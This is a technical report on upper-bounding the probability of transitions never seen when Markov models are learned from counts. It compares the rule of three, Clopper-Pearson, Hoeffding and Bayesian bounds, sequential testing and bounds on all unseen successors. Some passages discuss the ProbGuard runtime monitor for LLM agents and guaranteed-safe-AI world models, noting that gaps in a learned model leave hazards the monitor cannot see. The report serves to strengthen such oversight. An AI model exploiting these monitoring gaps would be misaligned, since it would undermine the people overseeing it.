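# Bounding the probability of unobserved and rare transitions in learned stochastic models

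## How a model is learned from counts, and what a zero count does to verification

Engineers who want to know how likely a machine is to fail often use a stochastic model, which lists the states the machine can be in and the probabilities of moving from one to another. When they do not know those probabilities, they run the machine and estimate them by counting the transitions. This works well for common transitions, but one that never occurred during the counting gets probability zero, and a program that checks the model for safety will then treat it as impossible. Statisticians and verification researchers have several ways to put an upper bound on the probability of unobserved transitions, and the bounds differ in what they cover and what they assume.

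### From counts to a model

The simplest model of this type is the Markov chain. It has a set of states, and the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the present state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more actions, and each state-action pair has its own probability distribution over next states, or successors. An MDP with a single action in every state is a Markov chain. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that chooses to move east and usually lands one square to the east, but with some probability its navigation fails and it ends up to the north.

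Designers can read the probabilities of a formally defined protocol off its definition, but they have to estimate those of a robot in the field. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) write #(s, a) for the number of times action a occurred in state s, and #(s, a, s′) for the number of those times that s′ came next. The empirical estimate of the transition probability is #(s, a, s′) / n, where n = #(s, a).

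*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to monitor AI agents built on large language models. It records runs of the agents, describes each moment as a short list of true-or-false facts, and learns a Markov chain over the resulting states. In the paper's household example, the agent went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded steps, so that transition gets probability 16.85%. The monitor uses the chain to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

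The example used from here on is smaller. A system is in the state *working* and has one action, *continue*. After 1,000 samples of this state-action pair the record looks like this:

```
working --continue--> working    1,000 of 1,000    estimate 1
working --continue--> failed         0 of 1,000    estimate 0
```

The second line has a zero count, so the estimate is 0, the value that makes the data most probable. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of 1,000 samples without a failure is (1 − p)^1000, which is largest at p = 0. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves more generally that, among all Markov chains, the one built from the transition counts of an observed run gives that run the highest probability. This chain is unique except for states and transitions that cannot be reached from the run's starting state.

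### What a verifier does with the model

A verifier takes such a model and computes the probability that a run of the system has some property. The basic property is reachability, which means that the run eventually enters a given set of states, here the failure states. In an MDP, the verifier can take the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, which covers the worst case. PRISM and Storm, two widely used verifiers, use value iteration by default. This method starts by giving each failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it replaces the value of each non-failure state with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. If a state has several actions, it keeps the largest average. After k rounds, a state's value is the greatest probability of reaching failure from that state within k steps.

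For the example the update is a single line:

new value of *working* = p × 1 + (1 − p) × old value of *working*

Starting from 0, this gives 1 − (1 − p)^k after k rounds. With the empirical estimate p = 0, the value is 0 after every round. The arithmetic is correct, and more computing time would not change the answer.

Proposals for AI systems with guaranteed safety rest on the same kind of check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical account of how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the world model lacks a transition into a harmful state, the system can still reach that state even when the proof is correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists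 world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but says they remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models, refining a predictive model as they act and verifying their behaviour on a symbolic abstraction built alongside it. Gaps in an agent's experience can then become gaps in its model. The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of AI-assisted modelling and proof that now plans to apply its work first to cybersecurity. In Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, the director expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proofs grow larger, and wants people to audit those parts carefully. A zero in a learned table of transitions is one such assumption, and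 it is easy to overlook because nobody wrote it down deliberately.

### A failure that 1,000 samples miss

Suppose that the true failure probability in the example is p = 0.0001, one in ten thousand. The chance that 1,000 independent samples contain no failure is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90.

Nine times out of ten, the analyst therefore gets the record shown above and a model in which failure has probability zero. If the system makes up to 10,000 further visits to the same pair, the chance that it fails is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63. A tester would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once.

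Other failure rates give a different mix of the two risks:

| True failure probability p | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Chance that it occurs in 10,000 further visits | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | above 0.9999 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | above 0.9999 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A test of 1,000 visits nearly always detects a failure that has probability p = 0.01 per visit. It nearly always misses one with p = 0.00001, but that failure probably will not occur in the next 10,000 visits either. Failures with probabilities between these are more likely to be missed in testing and then occur in use. The chance of both is greatest near p = 0.00024, where it is about 0.72.

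Over an unlimited run, the true and empirical probabilities of failure differ as much as they possibly can. The system in the example returns to *working* until it fails, so for any p above zero it eventually fails with probability 1, while the empirical model puts that probability at 0. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. The probability of ever tossing heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and a finite sequence of tails cannot distinguish the two cases. The 1,000 samples only slightly favour the wrong model over the right one, since they have probability 1 if p = 0 and about 0.90 if p = 0.0001, a ratio of 1.1.

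One common repair is to add a small constant to every count before dividing, which statisticians call Laplace smoothing. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) gives the usual reason, which is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, becomes infinite when the estimate gives zero probability to a symbol that can occur. Wang and colleagues also smooth their chain, because sparse data would otherwise make some states look unreachable, but they add the constant only to transitions that the rules of the domain allow. The smoothed probability of an unobserved transition depends mostly on the constant the analyst chooses, and smoothing gives no indication of how far off it may be. In the example, with two allowed successors, a constant of 1 gives failure a probability of 1/1,002, about ten times the true value, while a constant of 0.01 gives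 about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value.

Using prior beliefs about the failure rate does not avoid the problem. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) studied an underwater repair robot with some failures so rare that their rates must be estimated without any observations. They note that the estimate then depends heavily on the analyst's choice of prior. They also note that verification can amplify errors in single-number estimates, because its results are often nonlinear in those estimates, and they use ranges instead.

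A range must come with an error probability δ, which is the allowed chance, over the random draw of the data, that a stated bound is false. The confidence is 1 − δ. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die of unknown bias. If a given face has not come up in five throws and δ = 0.1, a standard inequality puts the probability of that face between 0 and 0.55. The range is wide because five throws give little information, but it does not rule the face out. The rest of this report uses n = 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05. With these values, the upper bound for one named failure is about 3/n, or 0.003, and the range still contains the true value of 0.0001.

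Putting such a range on every transition turns the MDP into an interval MDP, in which each transition probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. The verifier then computes the robust value, which is the worst result that any distribution within the bounds allows. In the example, the upper bound on failure is now positive, so the verifier can no longer return a risk of zero.

### Three kinds of absence

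A transition can be missing from a learned model for different reasons, and the 1,000 samples help with only some of them.

**An unseen successor of a sampled pair** is the case in the example. The analyst has listed the state *failed*, and the system has tried the pair many times without the transition occurring. This is evidence against a large transition probability p, since the transition is absent from n samples with probability (1 − p)^n, and if p were large it would very probably have occurred at least once.

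**A state-action pair never tried.** If the system never took an action in some state, the empirical estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. Samples from other pairs do not help unless the analyst knows of a link between them, such as a shared component. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let the probability of each successor of an untried pair range from 0 to 1. Software that fills the gap in some other way can do harm. For example, the learning algorithm R-MAX assumes that a pair it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward. This assumption suits an agent that should explore, but a safety check needs the opposite. To close the gap, someone has to try the missing action or forbid it. The analyst also needs the full list of actions in each state to know which pairs are missing, and Kueffner and colleagues point out that overlooking a single action can change the result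 completely.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, observe that a traditional MDP assumes the decision maker knows all the states and actions. Real decision makers often do not. For example, a person buying insurance may be unaware of some of the things that can go wrong. An analyst can add an unlisted state if it turns up during sampling, but otherwise the table of counts has no row or column for it, and so no entry to bound. It is worse if the state does turn up and nobody notices. The states in ProbGuard are combinations of true-or-false facts chosen by experts, and two situations that agree on all the chosen facts count as the same state. A hazard that none of the facts records would be counted as ordinary operation, and collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

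In practice the first and third kinds overlap. An unlisted state that can follow a sampled pair is also an unseen successor of that pair and takes up some of the pair's probability. The samples therefore still limit how likely it is, provided that an observer would recognise it as new. The samples give no information about what happens after the system enters that state.

### Three questions about what the samples missed

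Even for a single well-sampled pair, "the probability of what we did not see" can mean several things. The simplest is the probability of one failure that the analyst named before looking at the data, such as *failed* in the example. Another is the probability of the most likely successor among those that did not appear. The broadest is the total probability of all successors that did not appear, which is called the missing mass.

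The answers can differ widely. Suppose a pair has 100 failure states as possible successors, each with true probability 0.003, and one ordinary successor with probability 0.7. After 1,000 samples, any one failure named in advance has probability 0.997^1000, or about 0.05, of being unseen, so an analyst who asks only about that failure will seldom be misled by its absence. But about five of the 100 failures will be unseen on average, and the chance that at least one is unseen exceeds 99%. The most likely unseen successor therefore almost always has probability 0.003. The missing mass is larger, about 0.015 on average, because it sums the probabilities of all the unseen successors.

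The property under test determines which of these an analyst needs. If the specification forbids one particular event, a bound on that event's probability is enough. An interval MDP requires an upper bound on every unobserved transition, so the bounds must hold for all unseen successors at once, including the most likely one. If any unfamiliar state might be dangerous, or if nobody can list the candidates, the analyst needs a bound on the total probability of all unseen successors.

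## Bounding one named failure that has never occurred

In the running example, the analyst named one failure, the state *failed*, before testing began, and 1,000 samples then passed without it. If its true probability is p, a record that clean has probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The analyst can rule out every p that would make such a record less likely than δ. The largest value left solves

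(1 − p)^n = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this upper bound is 0.00299. Since the pair has only two successors, the bound also implies that the probability of staying in *working* is at least 0.997. As Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, the second bound uses no extra δ, because it holds exactly when the first does.

Writing δ^(1/n) as e^(ln(δ)/n) leads to a simpler formula. For small x, 1 − e^(−x) is almost equal to x, so the bound is close to −ln(δ)/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and rounding it to −3 gives the rule of three, 3/n. Both approximations raise the bound slightly, so 3/n is never below the exact value.

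The rule is usually attributed to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", but it is older. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons as "Hanley's simple formula". Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, medical writers discussed the rule as early as 1975, and its origin is unknown.

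Eypasch and colleagues limit the rule to n above 30. For smaller n it overestimates the bound, which errs in the safe direction. At n = 10 it gives 0.30, while the exact bound is 0.26. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact value from n = 3 upwards. At n = 10, however, it is slightly too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety bound.

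The exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small early trials, also works for any δ. With 1,000 failure-free samples, increasing the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the bound only from 0.003 to 0.014.

### What the 95% refers to

The 5% is the maximum chance, before the test starts and whatever the value of p, that the test will produce a clean record and lead the analyst to state a false bound. Suppose p is 0.004. Then 1,000 samples are clean with probability 1.8%, and in those cases the stated bound of 0.003 is false. In the other 98% of cases, the failure occurs at least once and the analyst does not state the bound. If p is 0.0001, the bound is true whenever the analyst states it.

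This does not mean that, given the record, p is below 0.003 with probability 95%. If a manufacturer tests 1,000 products, all with p = 0.004, about 18 will have no recorded failures, and the bound will be false for all 18. A customer who sees only those 18 reports will see only false bounds, even though the method worked correctly. The 5% applies to all tests started, including unpublished ones.

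The bound therefore involves two separate risks, as Scholz (2007) observes in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*. The first, p, concerns future operation, and the second, δ, concerns the data already collected. Scholz knew of no research on how to balance them.

Analysts often ask for a two-sided interval, which raises the upper bound. The usual construction gives each end half of δ. After a zero count the lower end is 0 and cannot be wrong, but its half of δ is still reserved because the method must also cover tests with failures. The upper end is therefore the p that solves (1 − p)^n = δ/2, which is 0.0037, or about 3.7/n.

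3/n is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, but the clinical paper *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* labels it as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is 23% higher. An analyst who needs only an upper bound may use 3/n, but has to make that choice before seeing the data. If someone reports 3/n after a clean test and a two-sided interval after any other test, the reported range will miss p about 6% of the time when p is just above 0.003.

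### Why other methods give other numbers

Clopper and Pearson published the general form of the exact bound in 1934. For any number of failures k, the upper end of their interval is the p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, or δ if only the upper end matters. With k = 0 this is the bound derived above. Other common methods give quite different upper ends for the same 1,000 clean samples:

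| Method | One-sided, δ = 0.05 | Two-sided, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0.0030 | 0.0037 |
| Wilson score with continuity correction | 0.0036 | 0.0048 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| Normal approximation | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the textbook interval, the observed frequency plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. With no failures both are 0, so the interval is [0, 0]. If the true p is 0.0001, 90% of tests see no failures and so give an interval that excludes p. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, measured a similar breakdown on a small Markov chain in which a rare outcome carries a large reward. From 500 samples, a normal interval with a nominal confidence of 95% contained the true average only 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 samples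 include a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite defect. It is always valid, but the width of its interval depends only on n and δ, so the interval has to be wide enough for the worst case, a probability of one half. Samples of a rare event vary much less than that. When no failures are observed, the exact method uses the actual probability of that result, about e^(−np), while Hoeffding's inequality uses the much larger bound e^(−2np²). In the example, it therefore cannot rule out any probability below 0.039, although a failure with that probability would be absent from 1,000 samples less than once in 10^17 tests.

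The ratio between the two bounds is √(n / (2 ln(1/δ))), which is about 13 here and grows with the square root of n. With five throws of a die, the bounds are close. Meggendorfer and colleagues' Hoeffding bound for a face that never came up is 0.55, and the Clopper-Pearson bound would be 0.45. But a bound of 0.003 requires about 166,000 samples without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 1,000 using Clopper-Pearson.

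Budde and colleagues surveyed statistical model checkers, programs that estimate the probability of a property by sampling runs of a system. Each run is a trial that either fails or does not, so the same formulas apply. Eight of the tools can work with a fixed number of samples. By default, three of these use Hoeffding's inequality, under the name Okamoto bound, and two use Clopper-Pearson. The other three use methods that can be wrong more often than δ allows, including the normal interval and the closely related Student's t interval.

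Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval. It needs at most 9,701 samples to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445. Clopper-Pearson needs the full 9,701 only when the probability is near one half. If no failure occurs, 183 samples give an equally narrow interval.

Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the corrected Wilson interval as valid for every p. The same three researchers, with Budde and Hartmanns, later classed it as unsound because at high confidence its error exceeds δ for some p close to 0 or 1, the values that matter for rare failures. Clopper-Pearson also needs care in software. Taken literally, the definition in the appendix of Kueffner and colleagues replaces the interval with [0, 1] whenever the count is zero, which discards the evidence from the failure-free samples. The formula for the upper end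 still works in that case.

### Best guesses, prior beliefs and the charge of pessimism

If the true p is 0.0001, the bound of 0.003 is thirty times the true value. Critics of the rule of three find this too pessimistic, and some would report a best guess instead. The oldest such estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, which treats all values of p as equally likely before any data. After s failures in n trials, it gives the probability of a failure on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the example, this is 1/1,002, the same value that Laplace smoothing with a constant of 1 gave.

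Laplace's starting assumption is a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about p before the test. Bayesian statistics updates the prior with the data, which does give a probability that p lies below some value. With the uniform prior, the updated density at p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the probability that p exceeds b is (1 − b)^(n+1). Setting this probability equal to δ gives the exact bound for n + 1 clean samples instead of n. Someone who accepts the uniform prior can therefore say that p is below 0.003 with probability 95%.

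Other priors that statisticians call noninformative give different limits. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, and its 95% limit in the example is 0.0019. Winkler and colleagues show that priors from the same family with even more weight near 0 and 1 can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that only two common noninformative priors, the uniform prior and one due to Zellner, agree with 3/n. These differences would hardly matter if the data contained many failures.

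Quigley and Revie, of the University of Strathclyde, proposed an estimate that minimises the largest expected error. In Quigley, Revie and Dawson, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, it takes the simple form 2/(5n) when there are no events and the observed frequency otherwise. All these numbers can be compared by asking how much confidence each would carry if someone used it as an upper bound. For a value b, this is 1 − (1 − b)^1000:

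| Number reported after 1,000 clean samples | Value | Confidence as an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Strathclyde estimate, 2/(5n) | 0.0004 | 33% |
| Average of p, Jeffreys prior | 0.0005 | 39% |
| Laplace's rule of succession | 0.0010 | 63% |
| 95% limit, Jeffreys prior | 0.0019 | 85% |
| 95% limit, uniform prior | 0.0030 | 95% |
| Rule of three | 0.0030 | 95% |

The bound 3/n is barely pessimistic. Suppose someone instead reported a bound of 0.002 after seeing no failures in 1,000 samples. If p were 0.0021, this would happen 12% of the time, so the bound would be wrong more than twice as often as δ = 5% allows. Any method that keeps its error rate below 5% for every p has to report at least 0.00299 after 1,000 samples with no failures, and 3/n gives 0.003.

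The Strathclyde estimate goes wrong when used to compare an old procedure with a new one, as its proponents recommend. In one of their examples, 2 of 500 feeding tubes caused a serious incident, a rate of 0.004. After a change of policy, 125 tubes were inserted without a known incident. The estimate for the new policy is 0.0032, and Quigley and colleagues conclude that the risk has fallen. But even if the change had no effect, there would be a 61% chance of no incidents in 125 tubes. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.024, which is too high to show whether the risk fell. That seems right with so little data.

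Their other complaint, that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism, is fair. If ten different machines each have 1,000 clean samples, adding their ten bounds of 0.003 gives a bound of 0.03 on the sum of their failure probabilities. But if the true sum is S, the probability that all ten records are clean is at most e^(−1,000 × S), so the data support a bound of 0.003 on the whole sum. The added bound is therefore ten times too high, and the analyst can avoid this by bounding the sum directly.

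Real prior knowledge can justify a much lower upper limit. Winkler and colleagues revisit an example from the 1983 paper, in which a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused such reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. For the new agent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%. With priors centred on the old agent's risk, that limit never rose above 0.4%, whether the priors were strong or weak. Anyone who doubts that the new agent resembles the old one has no reason to accept the lower limit.

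They also describe a case in which the upper bound was the less cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of the authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave a probability of just under 2% that she was ill, while their own estimate of the rate gave about 5%. Assuming a higher false-positive rate lowers the computed probability of illness, so an upper bound on the rate understates the danger. Similarly, if the unobserved transition in a learned model leads to a safe shutdown, raising its probability lowers the computed risk, so the verifier has to consider the low end of the range.

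As Tuyl and colleagues point out, the 3/n rule bounds the expected number of failures in the next n trials at three. Another mistake is to read it as a limit on the actual number. If p is 0.003, there is a 35% chance of more than three failures in the next 1,000 visits.

### What has to be true of the samples

The expression (1 − p)^n is correct only if the samples are independent and p stays the same. Suppose the tester restarts the machine ten times and takes 100 samples after each restart. If the machine always fails at once after a bad start and never fails after a good one, the 1,000 samples amount to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure put an upper bound of 0.26 on the probability of a bad start.

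If p changes during the test, the bound still holds for its average over the test, because a varying p makes a test with no failures no more likely than a constant p with the same average. The bound does not cover p after the test. For example, a part may wear out so that its failure probability climbs steadily from 0 to 0.006 over 1,000 samples. The average is 0.003, and the part passes the test about 5% of the time. If the climb continues, the average over the next 1,000 samples is 0.009. Kueffner and colleagues leave transition probabilities that change over time to future work.

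A cause of failure that was absent during sampling makes the bound even less reliable. Suppose the machine never fails when it is cool but fails on 20% of visits when it is hot, and the tester works in a cool laboratory. The tester will never see a failure. If the machine is hot for a tenth of its working life, the true failure probability per visit is 0.02, nearly seven times the bound. Every such test gives this result, so the error probability is 100%. More samples from the same laboratory move the bound further from the true value. After a million samples, the bound is 0.000003, but the true probability is still 0.02.

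Suppose instead that the tests run outdoors, with 100 samples on each of ten days, and each day has a 10% chance of being hot. A hot day would almost certainly reveal the failure, but there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten days are cool. The bound of 0.003 is then false in 35% of such ten-day tests, rather than the 5% the analyst assumes.

The remedy is to record the temperature and make it part of the state. The model then includes the state *working, hot*, in which nobody has tried the action, so the gap is visible. This only helps with causes that someone thought to record.

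The bound also assumes that the monitor catches every failure. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If a monitor catches each failure with probability d, the record looks clean with probability (1 − dp)^n and the bound becomes 0.003/d, so catching only half of the failures doubles the bound. If d is unknown, a clean record gives no bound.

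Finally, the analyst has to define the failure before looking at the data. In the earlier example of a pair with 100 possible failures, each with probability 0.003, nearly every record is missing at least one failure. An analyst who studies the record first, picks a missing failure and bounds it at 0.00299 is therefore almost always wrong. A bound that covers every unseen successor at once has to be larger.

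A subtler form of the mistake is to change the definition of failure after seeing the results. One failure occurs, and the team decides that it had an unusual cause and resets the count to zero. If the team would always excuse a first failure, it claims the 0.003 bound after one failure as well as after none. When p is just above 0.003, the team then makes a false claim 20% of the time. The correct bound after one failure in 1,000 samples is 0.0047.

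### Looking at the data more than once

Testers usually watch the failure count as they sample, rather than waiting for sample 1,000, and may stop as soon as the bound is low enough. Repeated checks usually raise the error probability, because each one is another chance to be wrong, but they don't when the count is zero.

To see why, let m be the first sample count at which the bound falls below the true p. A false statement can occur only if the record is still clean at m samples or later, and any record that is clean later was also clean at m. Every false statement therefore requires a clean record at m samples, which has probability below δ by the construction of the bound. This means the analyst can look after every sample and stop at any time. The last bound remains valid even after a failure occurs. If sample 1,001 is the first failure, 0.00299 is still a 95% upper bound on p, although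 it will not shrink any further.

The argument no longer holds if the analyst keeps stating ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds after the failure, which are about 4.74/n for one failure and 6.30/n for two. Each is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. But an analyst who states them continuously has more chances to be wrong, because a record that already contained a failure at m samples can later have so few failures for its length that the stated bound falls below p. For small p, the chance that at least one stated bound is false rises from 5% to 7.6% if the analyst continues past the first failure, and to 9.4% if they continue past the second.

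Much of the theory of statistical model checking for MDPs contains this error. The standard algorithm builds an interval MDP from samples, solves it, and repeats with more samples if the answer is not precise enough. Kueffner and colleagues list seven published algorithms of this type and report that six of them reuse the full δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. The seventh, from 2019, divides δ among the rounds, although its original code did not do so properly.

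Kueffner and colleagues also prove that, for some transition probabilities and small enough δ, any of the usual intervals is certain to exclude the true value at some point if it is recomputed forever.

The practical damage so far seems limited. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which existing tools based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because the intervals are wide enough to hide the mistake. A tool that uses the narrower Clopper-Pearson interval loses this protection. Budde and colleagues had warned that recomputing Clopper-Pearson after every sample until it is narrow enough is unsound, and UPPAAL SMC, a widely used model checker, does this by default. Of the ten tools in their survey that can sample until they reach a given precision, only two used a sound method, and both rely on Hoeffding's inequality.

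The analyst can avoid the problem by fixing the number of samples beforehand or by dividing δ among the looks. With looks planned at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 samples and so on, the analyst can spend half of δ on the first look, a quarter on the second, and continue halving. The bound after 1,000 samples without a failure is then 0.0037. Looking after every sample gives a looser bound. If look i receives a share of δ proportional to 1/i², the bound after the same 1,000 samples is 0.017.

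Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which give an interval after each sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true value, however long sampling continues. Their most efficient versions work like a betting game. For each candidate value q, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every sample at odds that would be fair if q were the true probability. If the odds are fair, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The analyst can therefore discard q whenever the gambler reaches 20 units, with an error probability of at most 5%.

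The gambler may use any prior to choose the bets. A poor choice widens the interval but never invalidates it. With the uniform prior, the gambler has 1/((n + 1)(1 − q)^n) units after n clean samples. Setting this equal to 1/δ gives an upper bound of about (ln(1/δ) + ln(n + 1))/n, which is 0.0099 in the example.

On a set of benchmark models, confidence sequences needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the 2019 algorithm, which is the only earlier one that Kueffner and colleagues consider sound. Part of the reduction probably comes from using the intervals to guide the search, which is possible because they are valid after every sample.

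For a transition that has never occurred, though, 0.0099 is more than three times the plain bound. A tester who will stop at the first failure doesn't need the larger bound. A tester who plans to keep estimating p after a failure has to reserve part of δ for those later estimates before the test begins.

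## Bounding every unobserved successor at once

An interval MDP needs an upper bound on every transition with a zero count, and one state-action pair can have many of them. Suppose the machine in the example can fail in 100 ways, each leading to its own state, and 1,000 samples include all but five of these failures. The upper bound of 0.003 holds for a single failure chosen before sampling, so it can't be applied to each of the five missing ones with the same confidence.

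A simpler method works if no failure has occurred. Before the test, the analyst defines a single event, "any of the 100 failures", and the bound of 0.003 covers their combined probability. But this bound rises with every failure. After four failures it is 0.0091, while a valid separate bound on each unobserved failure is 0.0076, as shown below.

### Why 3/n fails for successors picked from the record

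The 5% error rate in the rule of three applies to a failure specified before the test. Looking only at failures that did not occur selects for cases in which the rule is wrong.

The same thing happens with the most frequently observed outcome. Kontorovich and Painsky (2024), in *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm*, imagine a survey that asks 100 people for their favourite food and reports a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the winner's true share. The winner has at least one vote, so the lower end of the interval is at least 0.00025. If people choose evenly among more than 4,000 foods, every food's true share is below 0.00025, so the interval never contains the winner's true share.

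Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2005 that, under common ways of selecting results, ordinary confidence intervals contain the true value much less often among the selected results than among all results, as *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) explains. They also proved that no method can guarantee 95% confidence for an interval, given that its subject was selected, for every selection rule and all true values. An analyst can instead limit the chance of making any false statement about the selected results. For a learned model, this means that the bounds on the missing successors all hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

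### Dividing the error probability

The standard way to achieve this is to divide δ equally among the k possible successors. Each then has a chance of at most δ/k of getting a false bound, and the chance that at least one bound is false is at most the sum of these chances, which is δ. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. Putting δ/k in place of δ in the bound for a single failure gives

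ln(k/δ)/n.

For the 100 failures, the formula gives 0.0076. Its k counts all the successors that could have been missed. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn against correcting only for those that were. Suppose that each of the 100 failures has probability 0.005. After 1,000 samples, there is a 49% chance that at least one is missing, and when any are, it is usually only one or two. An analyst who corrects for only one or two failures states a bound of 0.0030 or 0.0037, both of which are below the true probability of 0.005.

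The bounds in an interval MDP must hold simultaneously for all state-action pairs. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore divide the total error probability δ equally among the |S×A×S| combinations of state, action and next state. A model with 1,000 states and four actions has four million combinations, so each gets an error probability of 0.0000000125 when δ is 0.05. If the analyst has sampled a pair 1,000 times, the upper bound for a zero count is then ln(4,000,000/0.05)/1,000, or 0.018. This is only six times the bound for a single named failure, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations.

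Meggendorfer and colleagues divide δ more efficiently. If the analyst knows which transitions are possible, only those need a share of δ, and a pair with a single possible successor needs none. They also use the independence of samples from different pairs to give each pair a slightly larger error probability than equal division does. In the model with 1,000 states, this lowers the bound by less than 0.00003.

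All of this requires a value for k. When a pair's number of successors is unknown, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes a lower limit p_min on every nonzero transition probability. Since the probabilities of a pair's successors sum to 1, the pair can have at most 1/p_min successors, and the paper divides δ by that number. With p_min = 0.001, for example, it would divide δ by 1,000.

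### A bound that does not grow with k

It is possible to do without both k and p_min, as Painsky showed in *Confidence Intervals for Parameters of Unobserved Events* (2025). The result concerns the most likely successor among those missing from the sample. A bound on its probability is also a bound on the probability of every other missing successor. The preprint, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), states the theorem as follows. For any distribution over a finite or countably infinite set of outcomes, the most likely unseen outcome has probability below

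T = min over r ≥ 1 of [q^(r−1) × (1 − q)^n / δ]^(1/r), where q = (r − 1)/(r − 1 + n),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

The maximum probability among unseen outcomes is hard to analyse, so the proof starts by replacing it with the r-norm, which is the r-th root of the sum of these outcomes' probabilities, each raised to the power r. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the r-norm is at least as large as the maximum. For large r, the largest term dominates the sum, and the r-norm is close to the maximum.

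The next step is to average this sum over all possible samples. An outcome with probability p is unseen with probability (1 − p)^n, so it contributes p^r × (1 − p)^n to the average. Painsky writes this as p multiplied by p^(r−1) × (1 − p)^n. Since the probabilities p sum to 1 over all outcomes, the total is a weighted average of the second factor and cannot exceed that factor's largest value, which occurs at p = q. This bound does not depend on the number of outcomes.

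The proof's last step uses Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Applying it to the sum and taking the r-th root gives the expression in the theorem. The best r depends only on n and δ, so the analyst can choose it before seeing any data. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.086 at r = 2, 0.0079 at r = 10 and 0.0103 at r = 20. Its minimum is 0.0078, at r just below 9.

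The table compares the bounds after 1,000 samples:

| What the bound covers | Upper bound, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| One failure named in advance | 0.0030 |
| All unseen successors, k = 10 | 0.0053 |
| All unseen successors, k = 100 | 0.0076 |
| All unseen successors, k = 1,000 | 0.0099 |
| All unseen successors, k = 1,000,000 | 0.0168 |
| All unseen successors, any k (Painsky) | 0.0078 |

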